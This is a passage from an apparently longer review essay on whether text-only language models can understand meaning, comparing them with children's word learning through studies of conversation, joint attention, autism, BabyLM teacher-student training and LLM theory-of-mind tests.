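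Children can also learn about things they will never see. Paul Harris and colleagues reported in *Germs and Angels* (2006) that young children are confident that germs exist. In *Abraham Lincoln and Harry Potter* (2009), Kathleen Corriveau and colleagues asked children whether people they could know only from what others had told them were real. Even three- and four-year-olds correctly judged that familiar historical figures had been real and that familiar fictional characters were made up. With unfamiliar characters, only children aged five and over used whether the story was realistic or full of magic to decide if the person was real.

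A speaker can refer to something without having perceived it. A girl who has heard only that Napoleon was a French emperor who lost a battle can ask whether he had a dog, and her question is about Napoleon, even though her connection with him is entirely second-hand, like Luke's with Peano. "Dinosaur" is a less pure example, because most children who know the word have seen pictures and plastic models, though none has seen a live one.

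Unlike a text-only model, the girl knows many other words first-hand. She has seen men, dogs and fights, and can use them to imagine Napoleon. Harnad says the same about blind people, who he thinks relate what sighted people tell them to their own experience. Even if a speaker could know any given word only from others, it doesn't follow that a single speaker could know every word that way. The elm and Peano examples have the same limitation, since Luke and the person looking at the tree have ordinary experience to draw on.

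Externalists can reply that someone in the community must have met Peano or be able to recognise a beech, but it doesn't have to be the speaker. If that holds for any one word, critics need a reason why it would fail for a speaker who depends on others for every word. Harnad's reason is that definitions would then be circular for that speaker. This is a good reason to doubt that she could recognise what her words refer to, but a weaker one to doubt that they refer, because other people still connect each word to the world.

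### What the argument threatens, and for which models

The argument from form mainly casts doubt on whether language models' words refer to things and whether the models grasp what a speaker means. The doubt about reference looks weaker if a word's history is enough for it to refer, and stronger if the speaker must be able to pick out the thing it refers to. The argument doesn't address felt understanding, and it does little to show that language models can't draw correct inferences or build usable representations of a subject. Bender and Koller's examples suggested that they couldn't, but models have since learned to do arithmetic and give sensible advice about catapults.

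Bender and Koller's conclusion applies only to models trained on form alone. They accept that a model might learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that this data reflects what speakers intended. In one of their thought experiments, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. They think it couldn't answer a question about how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Unlike this imaginary model, many current models train on pictures paired with text.

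Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think pictures are necessary or sufficient for reference. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds from millions of such recordings. The network would have far richer data than any language model, but it would still be predicting recordings. For its internal states to be about dogs, they would have to be selected for carrying information about dogs, not just about patterns in the pixels.

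For the same reason, they think attaching a finished language model to a robot doesn't alone give its words new reference. They see more promise in robots whose training combines vision, language and movement, because that training favours internal states that help the robot achieve its goals. Software tools may do something similar for a narrower range of words. Bender and Koller themselves mention computer file systems as something people can talk about, and a model that creates and deletes files is acting on the things "file" refers to. If it learns from whether those actions succeed, its connection to files doesn't depend only on what people have written. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that when a system combines a model with memory and tools, it isn't clear which part the content belongs to.

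None of this gives a model direct access to speakers' intentions. A photograph of an open window can help a model connect the word "window" with windows, but it doesn't show that a guest who says "It's cold in here" wants someone to close it.

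## Testing whether lack of conversation matters

If a guest says "It's cold in here" and a child doesn't realise that this is a request to close the window, she soon finds out, because the guest will ask again or close it himself. In a conversation, what a child hears next depends on what she has just said or done, whereas a text is the same whoever reads it. Psychologists call such exchanges contingent, and many think children need them to learn language.

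### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

Young babies can tell apart the speech sounds of any language, but between 6 and 12 months they lose much of this ability for sounds that the people around them don't use. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether hearing Mandarin would reverse the loss in American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes. Over four weeks, the babies came to twelve 25-minute sessions in which a Mandarin speaker read to them and played with them. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English.

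The researchers then played each baby one Mandarin consonant over and over, and sometimes switched to a similar one that English doesn't have. The babies had learned that if they turned their heads after a switch, they would see a moving toy, such as a bear banging a drum.

score = (% of switches when the baby turned + % of other trials when the baby didn't turn) / 2

A baby who always turned, or never did, would score 50%. The 10 babies who completed the Mandarin sessions averaged 65.7%, and the 11 in the English group averaged 56.7%. After five hours of Mandarin, the Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

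Another 28 babies were given DVD recordings of the same speakers, books and toys. Fifteen watched the video with sound, and 13 heard only the audio. Neither group did significantly better than the babies who had heard only English, although the recordings contained more Mandarin than the live sessions (about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000).

The difference between Kuhl and colleagues' live and video groups is unusually large. Strouse and Samson's *Learning From Video* combined studies that compared learning from video with learning in person. Kuhl's video group scored 1.39 standard deviations below the live group, while the average gap across studies of language learning was 0.27. Kuhl's groups were small, and six of the 16 babies who started the live Mandarin sessions didn't finish, compared with one of 16 in the video group. If the restless babies were the ones who left, the live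 group's average would be too high.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person holds babies' attention and makes them want to learn. Observers rated the babies' attention at 3.53 out of 5 with a live Mandarin speaker, 2.79 with video and 1.48 with sound alone. But the babies who watched the video learned no more than those who only heard it, so looking at the speaker wasn't enough. A live person also looks at the toy she is talking about, and babies follow her gaze, which may help them pick out the word. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes Kuhl's later account combining these ideas, in which babies learn statistically and a social partner acts as a gate by directing their attention, keeping them alert and giving them information at the right time.

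A partner can help someone learn without teaching them anything. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment in which 31 nine-month-olds, either alone or with another baby, touched a screen to play videos of someone speaking. The babies with a partner had more mature brain responses to the speech sounds, although they hadn't watched more videos, and the effect was greater for babies who had more new partners. The partners were too young to teach the sounds, so the researchers think that company made the babies more alert.

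Babies can also learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites a study in which 12-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms after hearing a CD at home. Their parents had been asked not to draw attention to the music. The First 1,000 Days models learned nearly all the sounds of English from audio, so recordings must contain the necessary patterns, even if a baby in a laboratory doesn't pick them up from a DVD.

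### Words over video chat

Unlike a visitor, a speaker on a DVD is on a screen and can't respond. Video chat separates these two differences, because the speaker is on a screen but can respond. In *Skype Me!* (2014), Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught invented verbs to 36 two-year-olds. Some children learned from an adult in the room, others learned from an adult on video chat, and the rest watched a recording of the adult talking to a different child, so her reactions didn't fit what they were doing. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* gives an example of the task, in which the adult turned a toy while saying "I'm meeping this toy". The children then saw two actions side by side and heard "Where is meeping?"

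According to *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers' Ability to Learn Language* (2013), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, the children learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from the recording. They also recognised the actions when different people performed them. Strouse and Samson calculate that the video chat group scored 0.31 standard deviations below the group taught in person, but with so few children, that difference could easily be due to chance.

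In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) got a different result with 176 toddlers and a harder task. An adult put one unfamiliar object in a bucket the child couldn't see into and another in a transparent bin. Then she looked into the bucket and said, "Here's a modi!" The only object the child could see was the wrong one, so he had to work out from her gaze that she meant the other. The adult was either in the room or on a screen. She either responded to the child, using his name and waiting when he looked away, or followed a script whatever he did. Each child had four chances to pick the modi, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

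| How the adult taught the word | Average score at 24 months | Average score at 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, scripted | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On screen, scripted | 2.18 | 2.00 |

The only children who did reliably better than guessing were those taught by a responsive adult in the room and the older ones taught by a scripted adult in the room. So by 30 months, children could learn a word from someone who ignored their reactions, as long as she was there in person. When the adult was on a screen, responding to the child didn't reliably help at either age.

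The two studies may not conflict. Roseberry and colleagues both taught and tested the verbs on a screen, repeated each verb 12 times, and began with a game that showed the children that the person on the screen could see them. Troseth and colleagues tested the children with real objects, and few toddlers had used video chat at the time. They also mention an earlier study in which more children learned the word if a parent simply pointed out that the objects on television were the same as the ones in the room. So part of the difficulty with screens is knowing that what happens on them has anything to do with the room, which is a different problem from a lack of conversation.

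### A boy who learned English mostly from television

In *Language Learning with Restricted Input*, Jacqueline Sachs, Barbara Bard and Marie Johnson (1981) studied a child who had gone largely without spoken conversation for years, whereas laboratory studies last hours or weeks. The boy, called Jim in the paper, could hear, but his parents were deaf and spoke very little. They signed to each other but not to him. Until he was nearly four, he heard English mainly on television, though he had some contact with other children.

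Jim learned to speak, but he put words together in ways that were odd for a child of any age. Once adults began talking with him regularly, his grammar improved quickly. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* cites the case as evidence that children can't acquire a language from television.

That conclusion is too strong, because Jim had learned many English words. He is also only one child, and nobody regularly used any full language with him, so he lacked more than conversation in English. Television dialogue is fast and rarely about anything in the viewer's living room. But his case suggests that a few years of listening to English without taking part can leave a child with poor grammar. Children who grow up in near-total isolation, such as the girl known as Genie, do much worse, but they have lost so much else that we can learn little about conversation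 itself from their cases.

### Learning from other people's conversations

Children often learn words that nobody meant to teach them. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan tested this in *Learning Words through Overhearing*, in experiments with 88 two-year-olds. An adult hid four unfamiliar toys in buckets, then found them one by one. Before opening one of the buckets, she said things like "I'm going to show you the toma." She said this either to the child or to another adult, ignoring the child as he watched.

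At two and a half, the children who overheard the word learned it as well as those the adult spoke to, whether it named an object or an action. At just over two, this was true for objects but less clear for actions. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, O'Doherty, Troseth and colleagues found that children who watched did better than children the adult addressed, both in person and on video. A follow-up suggested that toddlers learn best when they see or join a real exchange, rather than watch one person talk who gets no answer.

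Overhearing even provides some information that speech addressed to a child lacks. A girl who hears "you" only when someone is talking to her could conclude that the word is her name. She needs to hear other people call each other "you" to learn how the word works. Akhtar and colleagues cite research in which second-born children, who overhear their parents talking to an older sibling, used pronouns correctly more often than firstborns did, although their language developed at about the same rate overall.

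Boston University's *Study Finds Toddlers Can Learn Verbs Even in Non-Social Contexts* describes an experiment by Sudha Arunachalam that is closer to learning from text. Two-year-olds heard new verbs in informative sentences, without seeing the speakers or hearing a connected conversation. They could still use sentence structure to learn something about what the verbs meant.

These experiments are good evidence that a two-year-old can learn a word without taking part in a conversation. They are weaker evidence about how children begin learning words, because these toddlers had already spent two years talking with their families. Children may need to learn how conversations work by taking part in them before they can learn words from other people's conversations.

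### Children whom adults rarely address

In some communities, adults seldom talk to babies. *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (Casillas, Brown and Levinson, 2020) analysed day-long recordings of ten children under about three in a farming community in southern Mexico. Mothers there carry their babies on their backs while they work, and adults say little to a child until she starts initiating exchanges, usually around her first birthday. Yet the children babbled, said their first words and began to combine words at about the same ages as Western children.

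This makes it unlikely that children need the constant attention that many Western parents give. But ten children is a small sample, and Casillas and colleagues call their measures of development coarse. A child who says her first word on time might still know fewer words than others her age. In another Mayan community, a Yucatec-speaking one, children who heard more varied speech addressed to them at age two tended to have larger vocabularies a year later.

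*Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (2024) tested Tseltal infants' understanding by tracking where they looked when they heard a word. They recognised common nouns, much as American infants do. They also understood respectful terms that people in the community use only to greet adults, so they must have learned these by overhearing them, probably while carried on their mothers' backs.

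The Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands, also speak to their children rarely. Casillas and colleagues report an estimate by Alejandrina Cristia and others that children aged six months to three years hear at most about 4.8 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour. If a child is awake for 12 hours, that is up to

4.8 minutes × 12 = 57.6 minutes a day

This is little by the standards of many Western homes, but the babies in Kuhl's experiment had only five hours of live Mandarin in total, and a Tsimane child could hear that much speech addressed to her in less than a week. Tseltal babies also take part in brief exchanges, often without words, such as passing an object back and forth, and older siblings look after them. Children in both communities therefore learn language with some interaction, but with much less than researchers who studied only Western families might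 have thought necessary.

### Languages learned from screens

Some autistic children speak a language that nobody in their family uses with them. Marina Zhukova and colleagues (2021), in *Unexpected Bilingualism*, describe a Russian boy who learned English from the internet although the people around him spoke Russian. Mikhail Kissine and colleagues (2019), in *Noncolloquial Arabic in Tunisian Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, studied five children who spoke Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in cartoons and news broadcasts, rather than the Tunisian Arabic spoken in their homes. The children could use its grammar productively, rather than just reciting lines from programmes.

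These cases, if researchers have understood them correctly, are the best evidence that a person can learn a language without conversing in it. They also count against the view that Jim's grammar was poor simply because his English came from television. Attention may explain the difference. Some autistic children find letters, words and repeated videos fascinating, and a child who watches the same clip fifty times gets a lot of practice.

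The evidence, though, consists of small studies and individual cases. Researchers usually meet these children after they have learned the language, so they rely on parents' memories of what the children watched and who talked to them. The children also had families who cared for them and spoke to them in another language, so they may already have known what language is for. Videos also differ from text because they often show what the words refer to, as when a cartoon character holds an apple while saying "apple".

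### Agents that learn by communicating

One way to add conversation to a machine is to let it learn from whether it is understood. Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, argue that language models miss most of what makes human language learning work, and describe artificial agents that learn by communicating instead. In one kind of task, two agents observe the same scene. One picks an object and produces a word for it, and the other guesses which object it was. Both then find out whether the guess was right, and strengthen or weaken the connection between the word and the object's features. After many rounds with different partners, the agents share a vocabulary for picking out objects.

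Such agents connect words with objects from the start, which a text-only model can't do. But their worlds contain few kinds of things, and designers build in the agents' ability to sense a scene and take turns. It is also hard to tell how much the conversation contributes, because a system might learn the same words just by matching scenes with labels, as Vong and colleagues' model did with Sam's videos.

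Lennart Stöpler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried a similar reward with language models, using only text. One model had to pass on information in a message, and was rewarded if a second model could use the message to answer a question. Ungrammatical messages tended to do worse, so the reward contained some information about grammar. Training on this reward changed how the first model wrote but didn't improve its results on language tests.

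### Small models with a teacher

The BabyLM Challenge introduced an interaction track in 2025, in which a small "student" model can learn from the reactions of a larger "teacher" model but still receives a limited amount of language in total. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* to improve a model's conversation. Their student had been trained on 100 million words and wrote fairly grammatical English, but it replied "What's the matter?" when they asked what it liked to do in summer.

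The teacher rewrote the student's replies to make them clearer and more relevant, and further training made the student more likely to produce the improved versions. The student's replies became more grammatical and coherent. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level, as parents do with children, added little. In preliminary experiments, students that had read fewer than 100 million words often repeated themselves or stopped making sense, and didn't benefit reliably from rewards.

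In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had student models continue a fairy tale. A teacher scored each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and training then made high-scoring writing more likely. The reward also included a small bonus for length. A student that had read 90 million words before this practice ended up scoring higher than one that had read 500 million words and had no practice. By the researchers' count, the practice gave the student only about one million words of input, so it improved the scores at least as much as another 410 million words of ordinary reading.

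That comparison overstates the benefit of feedback because the count leaves out the more than 330,000 stories the student wrote. The same teacher also trained the student and judged its improvement, so some of the gain may reflect what that teacher scores highly. Feedback also did little for a student trained on only 20 million words before the practice. Its stories got longer but still scored almost zero, since feedback can reinforce good stories only if the student writes some.

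The practice had little effect on most of the standard tests. The largest gain was on entity tracking, which checks whether a model can keep track of things as a text describes changes to them. The student trained on the most text improved from 30.3% to 33.1%. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found a larger gain on this test, from 28.06% for the contest's standard model to 36.03% for the best model trained with rewards. But on grammar, the best of these models scored only 56.36%, not far above guessing, compared with 72.16% for the standard model. The rewards may not have caused the low grammar score, because the starting model also did poorly.

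The BabyLM organisers trained an interactive model, rewarding it according to how closely its story endings resembled the teacher's. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than the organisers' model trained only to predict the next word on several tests, including grammar and entity tracking. The contest's best results came from changing how models were trained to predict words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner among models limited to 10 million words of training text learned by filling in missing words, and its training program adjusted which words to hide during training.

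So far, interaction hasn't taught small models grammar better than prediction does, though it has helped them use what they've learned to tell stories or answer questions. These experiments also differ greatly from a child's conversations with its family. The teacher is itself a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, and it scores the quality of the student's replies, whereas a child can learn from whether asking for a biscuit gets it one.

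### What conversation supplies

Conversation could help a child by providing content, by making her pay attention or by correcting her. Text can provide most of that content. The DVDs contained more Mandarin than the live sessions. Children also learn words such as "you" partly from conversations they aren't in, and written dialogue is a kind of overheard conversation. Training on text was even enough for the original RoBERTa to switch between "a" and "the" about as often as people do in conversation.

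Attention and motivation seem to matter a great deal when babies learn, and they are probably the main reason a person teaches a nine-month-old better than a DVD does. A language model doesn't need help staying attentive or motivated, because pretraining has no equivalent of a baby looking away from the screen.

Correction is harder to replace. Adults often repeat a child's sentence correctly, as when a boy says "Want milk" and his father answers "You want milk?" Salhan and colleagues cite studies suggesting that children learn from such replies. Pretraining constantly corrects a model's guesses about somebody else's sentence, while the father responds to what his son was trying to say. Post-training can provide feedback on a model's own answers.

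Correction of one's own speech can't be necessary for understanding, because the boy Lenneberg described understood English without ever having spoken a sentence that anyone could correct. But people did talk to him and could see whether he had followed an instruction. No known child has learned a first language without any such contact, so cases like his can't rule out that people need a little of it. If they need it mainly to stay interested, that is no obstacle for a model. But if they need it to discover that other people mean something by the sounds they make, a model that has only read might be missing something more important than practice.

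## Testing whether lack of intention-reading matters

Michael Tomasello thinks that children learn words by working out what people mean. When an adult says a new word, she is trying to direct the child's attention to something, and the child learns the word by figuring out what that is. In *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions*, Tomasello and Akhtar (1995) describe a strong version of this theory, in which young children can learn new pieces of language only through joint attention with someone who already speaks it. If this theory is right, Vong and colleagues' model, which linked words in Sam's videos with whatever was in view when somebody said them, would be a poor description of what a child does.

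### When the adult names a different toy

A father says "Look, a digger!" while his daughter is staring at a pigeon. If children attached each new word to whatever they were looking at, she would think pigeons are called diggers.

The psychologist Dare Baldwin tested whether children make this mistake in *Infants' Contribution to the Achievement of Joint Reference* (1991). An experimenter taught made-up words to 64 infants aged 16 to 19 months. Sometimes she looked at and named the toy the infant was already looking at, and sometimes she looked at and named a different one. The infants learned the words when she named the toy they were already looking at. When she named a different toy, they showed no tendency to attach the word to the toy they had been looking at.

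An infant can avoid a mistake without learning the right answer, so in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, Baldwin (1993) compared 48 infants of three ages. She asked half of them questions like "Where's the peri?" and the rest "Where's the one you like?", to check that they weren't just choosing a favourite. Infants of 14 to 15 months didn't form stable links between word and toy even when the adult named the toy they were looking at. Only those of 18 to 19 months could learn the name of a toy the adult was looking at while they were looking elsewhere.

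*Grounding Word Learning in Space* describes a task in which Baldwin also made the timing misleading. The experimenter let the child play with two toys, then hid each in its own bucket. She looked into one bucket, said "Modi!", and took the toy out of the other. The first toy the child saw after hearing the word was therefore the wrong one. She later asked for the modi, and about two thirds of the time, children of about 19 months gave her the toy from the bucket she had looked into.

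In another of Baldwin's experiments, children heard a new word while looking at a toy. The speaker was either an adult looking at the toy with them or someone out of sight who seemed to be on the phone. The children seemed to learn the word only from the adult who was looking at the toy. *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* repeated the comparison with two-year-olds and measured learning in two ways. When asked, the children pointed to the right object only if they had heard the word from an adult who was playing with them. But when researchers tracked their gaze, the children looked at the right object in both cases. So they had learned to associate the word with the object without the adult's help, but they didn't treat the word as the object's name.

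### Words for things that nobody shows

Tomasello and Barton (1994), in *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts*, tested whether 24-month-olds could learn a word without being shown what it named as they heard it. An adult said "Let's find the gazzer", picked up two unfamiliar objects and put them back with a disappointed look, then found a third and looked delighted. The children learned "gazzer" as the name of the third object, and did so as well as children who had seen the adult find it straight away. If they had linked the word to the next object they saw, they would have chosen one that the adult had rejected. Children also learned a new verb as the name for something an adult did on purpose, not something she did as if by accident, even when the accident came first.

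Tomasello, Strosberg and Akhtar (1996) found the same with 48 children aged 18 months, in *Eighteen-month-old children learn words in non-ostensive contexts*. They then played a finding game with 60 other children, in which one object was always in a toy barn. The adult said "Let's find the toma", went to the barn and found it locked. The children never saw the toma after hearing its name, but they learned the word as well as children who had watched the adult take the object out.

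Tomasello and Akhtar's experiment tested whether children can tell what kind of thing a word names. Some two-year-olds first spent a couple of minutes playing with an unfamiliar toy. Others first sent a ball, a cup and a spoon down a chute or off a small catapult. Then each child watched the toy go down the chute or fly off the catapult as an adult cried "Modi!" Children in the first group, for whom only the action was new, took "modi" to mean the action. Those in the second group, for whom only the toy was new, took it to mean the toy.

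### Explaining the results with memory and attention

Some psychologists think that simpler abilities can explain these results. In one of Tomasello's studies with Nameera Akhtar and Malinda Carpenter, two-year-olds played with four toys, but an adult was there for only three of them. When she later looked towards all four and exclaimed "There's a modi!", the children chose the toy she hadn't seen before. They seemed to understand that people get excited about what is new to them.

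In *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, Samuelson and Smith (1998) ran a similar task with 48 children aged 18 to 28 months. This time the adult was present throughout, but she and the child played with the fourth toy at a special table with a glittery cloth. None of the toys was new to the adult, yet the children again chose the fourth. Samuelson and Smith concluded that a toy from an unusual setting stands out in a child's memory, and that the child attaches the word to whatever stands out.

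Gil Diesendruck and colleagues replied in *Two-Year-Olds' Sensitivity to Speakers' Intent* (2004) that taking a toy to a special table looks deliberate, so the children may have thought the adult cared about that toy. When the researchers made the move look accidental, children no longer favoured the toy. This shows that two-year-olds notice whether an adult acts on purpose, but not that they keep track of what the adult has and hasn't seen.

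The bucket task has a simpler explanation too. *Grounding Word Learning in Space* points out that each toy had its own side of the table, so a child who hears "Modi!" while the adult leans to the left could simply remember which toy belongs there. In its experiments, children's learning depended on whether the toys stayed in consistent places, and a computer model that linked words to objects through their locations reproduced the results. Location could also explain the locked barn result, since the toma had always been in the barn. The rejected objects are harder to explain. The adult's delight may have made the last object more memorable, but a child who learns words by noticing what pleases the speaker is already using a clue to what she wanted.

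### Eyes, hands and later vocabulary

Laboratory experiments make the adult's gaze easy to see. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, instead tracked the eyes of 17 infants, aged about one, and their parents while they played with three toys. The parents looked at their child's face 37% of the time, but the infants looked at their parent's face only 12% of the time. Even so, infant and parent were looking at the same toy for about a third of the session, because the infants watched hands. One or both partners were holding a toy 93% of the time, and people look at what they handle, so an infant who follows her mother's hand will usually look where her mother is looking.

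*Who Leads and Who Follows?* reports that infants look at the parent's face before following the parent's gaze more often at 15 months than at five months, but still in fewer than half of cases. This makes it doubtful that one-year-olds normally learn words by checking the speaker's eyes. They could still be reading intentions, because a speaker's reach for a cup shows what she wants at least as clearly as her eyes do. One-year-olds have also linked a new word with an object that an adult pointed to, but not with one she merely grasped, unless she first signalled that she was communicating with them.

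The same disagreement affects research on vocabulary. Children who spend more time in joint attention tend to know more words later, but *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, notes that most of this evidence is correlational. For example, a talkative child may draw her parents into more shared play. Experiments with autistic children provide somewhat better evidence of a causal link. According to *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language*, some programmes that teach joint attention also improve language in children whose joint attention improves.

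Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, compared how well two kinds of joint attention predict children's vocabulary. They filmed 39 mothers playing with their 12-month-olds and examined what happened around 634 occasions when a mother named a toy. One measure required only that both partners looked at the toy for at least half a second. The other required that one partner tried to share attention, the other responded, and the first acknowledged the response. Both measures helped predict how many words the children could say at 15 months, even after the researchers accounted for how many they could say at 12 months and how often their mothers named things.

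The measure that required a sequence predicted vocabulary better, though its advantage was modest for families the researchers had left out of the calculation (an average R² of 0.62 compared with 0.57). It counted touches and gestures as well as looks, so it may have done better partly because it picked up shared attention that involved hands. The result favours Tomasello's view, but not strongly enough to settle the matter.

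### Autism as a partial removal case

Many autistic people find it hard to tell what non-autistic people mean, so autism is the nearest thing to a case where intention-reading has been removed. In *Do Children with Autism Use the Speaker's Direction of Gaze Strategy to Crack the Code of Language?* (1997), Simon Baron-Cohen, Dare Baldwin and Mary Crowson used Baldwin's task to compare autistic children with children who had learning disabilities and similar language skills. When the adult named a toy that the child wasn't looking at, about 70% of the comparison group learned the right name, but fewer than a third of the autistic children did. The autistic children tended to attach the word to the toy they were looking at, the error that Baldwin's infants had avoided.

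Later research complicates this result. In *Word Learning in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Rhiannon Luyster and Catherine Lord (2009) matched young autistic children with other children who could say about as many words. The two groups learned new words about equally well, even when they had to follow the adult's gaze. Thorup, Nyström and colleagues (2021), in *What are you looking at?*, note that autistic children engage in less joint attention than other children but have followed gaze just as much in several experiments. Some of the apparent difference may come from what researchers measure. In *Baby Geniuses*, an article about Chen Yu's laboratory, Oppenheimer (2026) reports that many autistic children share attention well with their parents by following the parents' hands.

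Autistic children can also read intentions in other ways. Malinda Carpenter, Bruce Pennington and Sally Rogers (2001) gave a version of Meltzoff's failed-attempt test to young autistic children, who were about as likely as other children with developmental delays to complete the actions the adult had tried to do. Melissa Preissler and Susan Carey (2005) found that autistic children who didn't use a speaker's gaze to learn a word could learn one by elimination. If a child sees a cup and a strange gadget and someone asks for the "blicket", he can choose the gadget because he knows what a cup is called.

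Some autistic people have rich language but find other people's intentions hard to read. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who didn't speak until she was about three and a half, has written many books. She told the neurologist Oliver Sacks she often felt like "an anthropologist on Mars", because she had to work out by study what others seemed to grasp at once. She compared her memory to a library of videotapes she could replay to predict how people would behave. Her case, like those of the children who learned a language from the internet or from cartoons, suggests that there is more than one way to learn.

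But Grandin did work out what people meant, and it would be wrong to describe autistic people as unable to do this. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, 2019) argues that many classic findings failed to replicate, and that the tests often measure skill with language. The sociologist Damian Milton suggests that the difficulty is mutual, since non-autistic people also misread autistic people. In experiments by Catherine Crompton and colleagues, chains of autistic adults passed along a story as accurately as chains of non-autistic adults. Autism therefore shows that a child can learn language without relying much on a speaker's gaze, but it can't show whether a child could learn language without reading intentions at all, because nobody has found such a child.

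### Predicting a writer

A text-only model can't follow anyone's eyes or hands, but it might still have to infer what writers want and believe, because those things affect what they write next. Jacob Andreas (2022) makes this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A large collection of text contains the work of people with different knowledge and goals, many of whom contradict one another, so to predict accurately, a model has to adjust to the person who is writing.

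In a simple case, the calculation looks like this:

probability of the next word = sum over kinds of writer of (probability that this kind of writer wrote the text so far × probability that such a writer would use the word next)

Suppose half of all film reviewers liked a film and half hated it. After "Overall, I thought it was", those who hated it write "terrible" 30% of the time and those who liked it 1% of the time. A model that ignored the rest of the review would give "terrible" a probability of 0.155. Suppose one reviewer writes that she looked at her watch four times, which makes it 90% likely that she hated the film. A model that used this detail would give "terrible" a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.27. If the next word is "terrible", the loss falls from about 1.9 to 1.3. Training therefore rewards a model for working out the reviewer's opinion, even though nobody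 has labelled the review with that opinion.

Andreas illustrates the argument with a small network trained on artificial documents by writers who held conflicting beliefs. The network learned to continue a document in line with the beliefs of whoever had started it. He also discusses a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

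The formula describes what a good prediction should take into account, but a network can approximate the result with shortcuts. For example, words like "watch" and "yawn" might make "terrible" more likely even if the network has nothing that deserves to be called a representation of a bored person. Andreas claims only that models sometimes partially infer beliefs and goals. Tests are needed to determine how well they do it.

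### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and intend. The standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the task's story, a boy puts his chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. The child must say where the boy will look for it. The correct answer is the first cupboard, where the boy still thinks it is. Three-year-olds usually choose the cupboard where it really is, but most children answer correctly by about age five.

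In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski tested language models on 40 new tasks of this kind, which a research assistant had written so that the models couldn't have memorised them. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with the performance of six-year-olds.

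Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that a good score could be misleading. In one standard story, a woman finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She can't see inside, so she thinks it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the woman would believe the label, even though she could now see the popcorn. The model seemed to have recognised the type of story without accounting for what the woman could see.

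In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues changed such stories one detail at a time to find out why models failed. Often the model had not made the commonsense inference that someone who looks at a transparent bag will recognise what is in it. That is a real failure, but it may have more to do with knowing how transparent bags work than with reasoning about what people think.

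*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models from five families on stories that implied whether a character knew where an object was. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what the character knew, although patterns in language didn't fully explain how people answered. People also make mistakes. In research described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adults who knew where an object really was overestimated the chance that a mistaken character would look there. The same collection reports that models often match or exceed people's accuracy on the classic tasks but become less reliable when researchers change the format.

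### How a model keeps track of a belief

A model could pass such a test by recognising a familiar plot, so some researchers have examined what happens inside the model. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, processed simple stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and they may or may not be able to see each other.

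The model gave each character, object and drink an internal marker for the order in which it appeared, and stored the markers for Bob and the bottle with the one for beer. To answer what Bob believed was in the bottle, it used his marker and the bottle's to find the right drink. If the story mentioned that Carla could see Bob, the model created another marker, which let it take Bob's actions into account when answering questions about her beliefs. To test this account, the researchers moved markers from one story into the processing of another, and the answers changed as they had predicted.

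*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports a related mechanism. Models used the same internal slot for what a character believed and for what was true, and kept the two apart by controlling which information reached the slot. They also used it for beliefs about other people's beliefs. These mechanisms are more than a memory of the Sally-Anne test, a well-known version of the false-belief task, but they are very specific. A system that can look up who saw which drink may not be able to tell that a guest is bored.

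### Hints, irony and white lies

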